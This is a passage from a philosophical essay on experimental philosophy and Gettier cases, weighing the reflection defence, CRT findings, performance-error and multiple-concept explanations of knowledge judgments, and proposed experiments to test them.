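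A psychologist who wants to know whether luck makes people less willing to grant knowledge needs only the pattern of judgments, but a philosopher who uses the hospital case as a counterexample needs the answer itself to be right. If most people in one country think Paul knows, it does not help the philosopher that people there and in another country both find the clock case more like knowledge. So Knobe could be correct about the data without having answered the experimentalist challenge. A change to a story that raised knowledge denial in one country and lowered it in another would be evidence against Knobe's own claim.

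### The reflection defence

Ludwig and Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, object that surveys collect the wrong judgments. Kneer and colleagues put the argument this way:

1. Judgments about cases are relevant to philosophy only if they result from careful reflection.
2. Experimental studies do not examine judgments that result from careful reflection.
3. So the findings of these studies are not relevant to philosophy.

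Kauppinen distinguishes "surface intuitions", which are whatever people happen to answer, from "robust intuitions". On his account, to say that Paul doesn't know is to predict how people would answer if they were competent with the concept, considered the case in good conditions, and were influenced only by the meaning of "know". Ludwig illustrates the last condition with a fit young man who crosses his living room to answer the phone. The man did try to walk across the room, but many people would probably refuse to say so. We usually talk of trying only when something is difficult, so saying that he tried is misleading, though true.

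Ludwig also argues that a majority can be wrong about its own concepts. Many people think a fair coin becomes more likely to land tails after a run of heads. And suppose we asked people in a park which of these series has more members:

0, 1, 2, 3, …
1, 3, 5, 7, …

Ludwig predicts that if people were asked whether there are more whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) or more odd numbers, most would choose the whole numbers. In fact there are equally many, because we can pair 0 with 1, 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and so on, leaving no number in either series unpaired. Nobody would take these survey answers as a reason to doubt the mathematicians.

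The example shows that majorities can be wrong, but it fits the Gettier debate less neatly than Ludwig suggests. The pairing is a proof, and philosophers have no comparable proof for the stopped clock. People also ordinarily have two tests for which collection is larger. They pair off the members, or they notice that one collection contains everything in the other and more. The two tests never conflict for finite collections, but they do here, and mathematicians kept the first. Ludwig sees this as discovering what the concept of number required, but one can also describe it as improving the concept. Philosophers who deny that Wanda knows the time may likewise have improved on the ordinary concept of knowledge.

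The defence also depends on what "reflection" means. Kneer and colleagues call a judgment *thinly* reflective if it results from attention, focus and effort. The second premise can be tested in this sense, and their own experiments count against any large difference between quick and careful answers. But Machery and colleagues think the link between Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) scores and knowledge denial in the 24-site survey gives the defence some support, because careful judgments might be universal even if quick ones vary. If a method demonstrably made people reflect and moved their answers well towards those of philosophers, that would be good evidence for this version of the defence. If such a method did not change the answers in a large sample, the defence would need a different idea of reflection.

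*Thick* reflection requires more than effort. For Kauppinen it requires dialogue, in which a questioner varies the examples, asks for reasons and points out inconsistencies until the answers show which rules the person is really following. Similarly, someone who adds 57 and 68 but forgets to carry the one will get 115, but we don't conclude that they have an unusual concept of addition, because they will accept the correction when we point out the mistake. For Ludwig, the judgment has to come from mastery of the concept alone, not from background beliefs, loose analogies or guesses about what the questioner wants. Ludwig compares a survey to an attempt to measure gravity by timing disks as they slide down ramps of unknown slope and friction. The average time would tell us very little about gravity.

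### Is thick reflection what philosophers do?

Kneer and colleagues have two objections to thick versions of the defence. One is that these versions misdescribe how philosophers work. Neither Gettier nor his readers compared the ten-coins case with a series of other cases before concluding that Smith lacked knowledge. Philosophers usually compare cases after judging them, to explain their judgments. It is also unclear whether many of their judgments come from mastery of a concept alone. If only thickly reflective judgments count, we would have to discard many of the judgments philosophers have relied on.

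The other objection is that these versions avoid refutation only by stipulating what "reflective" means. If a judgment is reflective only when nothing but the concept influenced it, then any study that finds some other influence has, by definition, studied unreflective judgments. Kneer and colleagues also suspect that defenders substitute a stronger claim for a widely accepted one. The first premise is attractive because nearly everyone agrees that philosophy shouldn't depend on gut reactions, but it doesn't follow that philosophy should depend only on the results of Socratic dialogue.

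Kauppinen can answer the first objection well. Much of the dialogue takes place before we consider a thought experiment, because we have used the concept for years and other people have corrected us. The dialogue then continues in print. Kauppinen's example is a debate about whether a sincere value judgment must motivate the person who makes it. Charles Stevenson claimed in 1937 that anyone who recognises something as good becomes more inclined to act in its favour. Henry Aiken replied in 1944 that one can acknowledge that Tchaikovsky's music is good without any wish to hear it. Richard Hare then suggested that people sometimes call a thing good meaning only that others think it is. Both sides now accept many of the same judgments about particular cases, though they still disagree about the theory.

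On this view, the verdict on Gettier cases is reflective because of the decades of argument since 1963, however quickly the first readers made up their minds. In *On the Limitations and Criticism of Experimental Philosophy*, Bach lists the neglect of these reflective and social elements among the standard criticisms of the field. It is a fair criticism of surveys that give people two minutes alone with a story. But long discussion can also entrench a mistake, particularly if people who disagree leave the subject.

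Kauppinen can answer the charge of stipulation too, because the dialogue has no guaranteed result. If most people continued to say that Paul knows however carefully we questioned them, then by Kauppinen's own standard philosophers would have to stop claiming that their view matched the ordinary concept. The charge is a bigger problem for Ludwig, who argues that people with the same competence and the same understanding of a story would give the same answer, so when answers vary, some of them must come from something other than competence. That follows only if everyone has the same concept, and the surveys were meant partly to find out whether they do.

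Hannon (2018), in *Intuitions, reflective judgments, and experimental philosophy*, argues that there is truth on both sides of the dispute between experimental philosophers, who wonder why their colleagues ignore the surveys, and those colleagues, who wonder how surveys could shed light on traditional problems. A sensible compromise would be to use surveys to find which judgments need a defence, and argument to decide whether the defence succeeds. Philosophers could then no longer call it obvious that Wanda doesn't know the time, but they would not have to give up the claim just because most Americans rejected it.

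Kauppinen acknowledges that, in practice, dialogue may lead people to the questioner's preferred answer. That may be what happened to the Warsaw philosophy students in their epistemology course. An experiment could test for this by having two skilled questioners, one who believes that Paul knows and one who believes that he doesn't, each talk to a random half of a group of lay people. If nearly everyone ended up denying knowledge, the thick version of the defence would have strong support. If each half ended up agreeing with its questioner, the answers would reflect the questioners' persuasion.

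### Is granting knowledge a mistake?

Machery and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the correlation with the CRT. They compare the hospital case to the sentence "The old man the boat". Most readers take "the old man" as a phrase, find no verb, and decide that the sentence is ungrammatical. In fact "man" is the verb, and the sentence means that old people crew the boat. Readers who reject it know English perfectly well. They have made a performance error, because a familiar phrase at the start misled them. The argument is that something similar happens with Paul:

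1. People with high CRT scores are less likely to go with their first reaction.
2. They are also more likely to deny that Paul knows.
3. The best explanation is that Paul's belief looks like knowledge at first, and that reflective people notice that the resemblance is superficial.
4. So people who say that Paul knows are making a performance error.

If this is right, the people who grant knowledge and the people who deny it have the same competence, but only one group uses it properly. Machery and colleagues see this as support for a "core epistemology", a universal way of thinking about knowledge.

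But a correlation with test scores shows only that high scorers judge differently. Reflective people are also less likely to believe in God, and few philosophers would say that this refutes theism. We can correct people who misread the sentence about the boat without knowing how they score on puzzles. We can point out that "man" is the verb, or replace it and write "The old steer the boat", which nobody has trouble with. Readers then see that they were wrong by their own standards. To show that high scorers are right about Paul, researchers would need a similar way to show people who say he knows that they are mistaken by their own standards too.

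Hawke and Schoonen divide the hospital case into two parts, the phone call about the stranger and the fact that Paul's wife is in another hospital. They had another purpose, but researchers could base a test on this division. Participants would first read only the part about the call and say whether it gave Paul any knowledge about his wife. Hawke and Schoonen think it obviously didn't, wherever she is. Participants would then read the second part and say whether Paul knew that she was in hospital.

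People who said that the call told him nothing about her, but also that he knew, could be shown both answers and asked to explain them. If most withdrew "he knew", they had probably made a slip. If they stood by it, perhaps because he had good reasons and turned out to be right, they would seem to have a different view of what knowledge requires. The direction in which people change their minds would also be evidence. Hardly anyone who has understood the sentence about the boat goes back to calling it ungrammatical. If granting knowledge is the same sort of error, many people should move from "he knows" to "he doesn't", and few should move back.

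Suppose that low scorers grant knowledge more often because they read less carefully and failed to notice that the patient was a stranger. Step 3 would then be wrong, because reflection, meaning doubting one's first answer, would not explain the difference. But these people would have misunderstood the story rather than what knowledge is, and they might well share the philosophers' concept. The conclusion about a common competence could therefore be true even if Machery and colleagues were wrong about what separates the two groups.

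Even if the argument showed that people who grant knowledge in Gettier cases are misapplying their own concept, it would tell us only what the ordinary concept is. People could all share a concept and still be wrong about what it applies to, as they once were when they thought whales were fish.

### Reasons that come afterwards

Kneer and colleagues give nearly the opposite account of reflection. In their view, it usually leaves a judgment about a case unchanged and leads people to look for reasons to support it. They contrast this with the tasks that psychologists study, on which people often make mistakes they can recognise themselves. People will change their answer when they see that a ball can't cost 10 cents, but someone who is confident that Wanda knows the time sees nothing to correct, so thinking more only produces more arguments for that judgment.

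Machery is an author of both papers, with different co-authors. He and his 2017 co-authors cite a draft of the other paper, then titled "A refutation of the reflection defense", and admit that it isn't clear how to reconcile the results. When Kneer and colleagues review earlier tests with the Need for Cognition scale and the CRT, they cite two studies that gave the defence little support, but not the 24-site survey. Mixed evidence can reasonably lead to different conclusions, but the papers can't both be right about what reflection typically does to a judgment about a Gettier case, and neither is the settled view of experimental philosophers.

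The evidence that reflection only produces reasons is mostly that participants' answers didn't change, but this could also happen if they hadn't reflected much. Some indirect support comes from research on how poorly people know their own reasons. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, describes a 1977 experiment in which shoppers judged the quality of stockings in a row. They chose the rightmost stockings four times as often as the leftmost, but when asked why, they talked about the knit or the workmanship. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith has used such findings to argue that reflection is much less valuable than philosophers suppose.

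Ambardekar replies that Kornblith's findings count against reflecting alone. In a conversation, someone else can challenge a bad reason, and Kornblith has not shown that this fails to improve people's beliefs. Ambardekar does not claim to have shown that reflecting with others is reliable overall. But if the reply is correct, the findings count more against thin reflection than against the dialogue Kauppinen recommends.

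An experiment could test the two accounts of reflection by having people answer, explain their answer, reread the story and answer again. If reflection mainly produces reasons for the first answer, nearly everyone should keep that answer, whichever it was, and become more confident in it. If reflection corrects errors, people who said that Paul knew should switch much more often than people who said that he didn't. The result might well be mixed. Readers who had missed that the patient was a stranger would switch, while those who had noticed and still thought that Paul knew would defend their answer.

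### One concept, several, or a loose word

Perhaps neither group is making a mistake:

1. If people still disagree about a case after they have understood it and corrected any slips, they are applying different concepts.
2. Some people would still disagree about Gettier cases.
3. So people use the word "know" for more than one concept.

Kauppinen objects that disagreement requires a shared concept. If I used "know" for justified true belief and you used it for something stricter, I could say that Paul knows, you could say that he doesn't, and we would both be right. But people who argue about Paul seem to contradict each other, so they must share a concept.

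This isn't decisive, because people can think they disagree when they don't. Two people can argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable until they notice that one is using the word as a cook would and the other as a botanist would. Kauppinen also accepts that if, say, Americans and South-East Asians still differed systematically after careful dialogue, we could conclude that they had two concepts. So the argument's weak point is its second premise, which has little evidence behind it. Nobody has taken large numbers of lay people through a long discussion of the hospital case to see who still disagrees.

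A simpler explanation is that people share a concept but use the word loosely, as when fans say they "knew" their team would lose. Machery and colleagues favour this explanation of the 24-site survey. It would explain why agreement was much wider on the second question than on the plain one. Many participants must have said first that Paul knew and then that he didn't, which can't be explained by different people having different concepts.

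Treating the second answer as the strict one is hard to justify. Kauppinen notes that when researchers use a control question to exclude people who take knowledge to be a feeling of certainty, they have already decided which sense of "know" matters. A philosopher who agreed with Sartwell that knowledge is true belief could say that the first answer was sincere and that the wording of the second question led people to abandon it. The best evidence against this is still Nagel and colleagues' finding that people withdrew an attribution of knowledge far more often in Gettier cases than in ordinary ones.

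Perhaps the ordinary concept doesn't settle the matter. Ludwig points out that many words are vague or incomplete. "Know" might have clear rules for everyday situations but none for a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. People forced to choose between yes and no would then divide more or less arbitrarily, and it would be pointless to ask which of them were mistaken. They would probably be unsure of their answers, but most participants in the 24-site survey were not. Of those in the regressions, about three quarters reported more than 66% certainty on the plain question, and 86% did on the second. People can be confident about arbitrary choices, so a better test would be to offer the answer "it could be described either way" and see whether people chose it more often for Gettier cases than for ordinary ones.

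### Arguments instead of intuitions

Some philosophers think the whole debate rests on a mistake about what philosophers do. Cappelen, in *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, asks whether it is characteristic of philosophers to rely on intuitions as evidence, and answers no. Max Deutsch has defended a similar view, with Gettier as a main example. The argument is short:

1. Surveys of intuitions threaten philosophers' conclusions only if philosophers use intuitions as evidence for them.
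2. Philosophers use arguments as evidence instead.
3. So the surveys are no threat.

Gettier's paper gives this some support, because it gives reasons why Smith lacks knowledge rather than just asserting it. Smith doesn't know how many coins are in his own pocket, and he based his belief on the coins of a man he wrongly expected to get the job.

Those are good reasons only if knowledge requires some connection between a person's grounds and what makes the belief true. Someone who thinks Peter still knows there is a watch on his table after the burglar has swapped it may reject that requirement. To persuade them, a philosopher would probably appeal to further cases, and so to further judgments. Andow (2021) raises a different objection, that some features of philosophical practice are easier to explain if philosophers use intuitions as evidence. The rejection of the justified-true-belief analysis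 looks like one of these features. Philosophers agree that the analysis fails but have never agreed on why Smith lacks knowledge. If they relied only on arguments, it would be odd for them to be so sure of the conclusion while disputing every argument for it.

Researchers could test whether philosophers and lay people rely on reasons when they judge that Smith doesn't know. Philosophers could read a convincing objection to their favourite explanation of why he doesn't know. If their confidence in the judgment stayed the same, they were probably not relying on that explanation. Some lay people could read the ten-coins case with Gettier's reasons, and others without them. The results would give Cappelen and Deutsch some support if those reasons changed many minds and equally well-written reasons for the opposite answer changed few.

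### Are Gettier cases too strange to judge?

Machery's book bases its recommendation to suspend judgment both on survey results and on the argument that cases of interest to philosophers tend to have features that make ordinary judgment unreliable. Hawke and Schoonen discuss three of these features. Irrelevant details may influence the reader. The situation may be so unusual that nobody has everyday practice with it. Or the case may separate things that normally go together, such as good reasons and a real connection to the facts, so that our usual rules of thumb stop working. If Gettier cases have such features, even widespread agreement about them could be mistaken.

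Hawke and Schoonen argue that the hospital case is harmless in all three respects. Irrelevant details can influence any judgment. If Sam has read in a respected newspaper who lost an election, we judge that Sam knows who lost. Our liking for Sam may influence that judgment, but we don't normally suspend judgment about what our friends know.

The case is also less unusual than it looks, because its parts are ordinary. Suppose Ann asks Bob whether Carol eats meat. Bob says that Carol is a vegetarian, but he is thinking of a different Carol. Ann has learned nothing about the Carol she meant, even if that Carol happens to be a vegetarian too. Paul's phone call is the same kind of mix-up. Separating things that normally go together doesn't always confuse people. Truth and good reasons usually go together, but people can still make sense of a reasonable belief that turns out to be false.

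This is the best argument anyone has made for trusting a judgment about a Gettier story. If it succeeds, one trustworthy counterexample is enough to refute the justified-true-belief analysis, because the analysis covers every case. This holds whatever people think about the stories involving clocks and watches.

But the argument depends on the assumption, shared by Machery and Williamson, that ordinary judgments about who knows what are generally accurate in everyday situations. Peter's situation is about as everyday as Paul's, and most people say that Peter knows there is a watch on his table. Anyone who trusts ordinary judgment about Paul needs a special reason to distrust it about Peter. Without one, the assumption counts against both the view that knowledge is justified true belief and the view that a belief is never knowledge if luck made it true.

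The defence of the hospital case would be weakened if people's reason for denying that Paul knew were unrelated to the mix-up over names. The most obvious such reason is his false belief about which hospital his wife is in. Researchers could remove that belief from the story by having Paul phone a central helpline that confirms only that a Mary Jones is in hospital somewhere in the city. If about as many people still denied that he knew, Hawke and Schoonen would have good evidence that readers were responding to the mix-up. If the share who denied it fell to the level of the clock case, the most reliable result in the surveys would have less to do with accidentally true belief than almost everyone has assumed.
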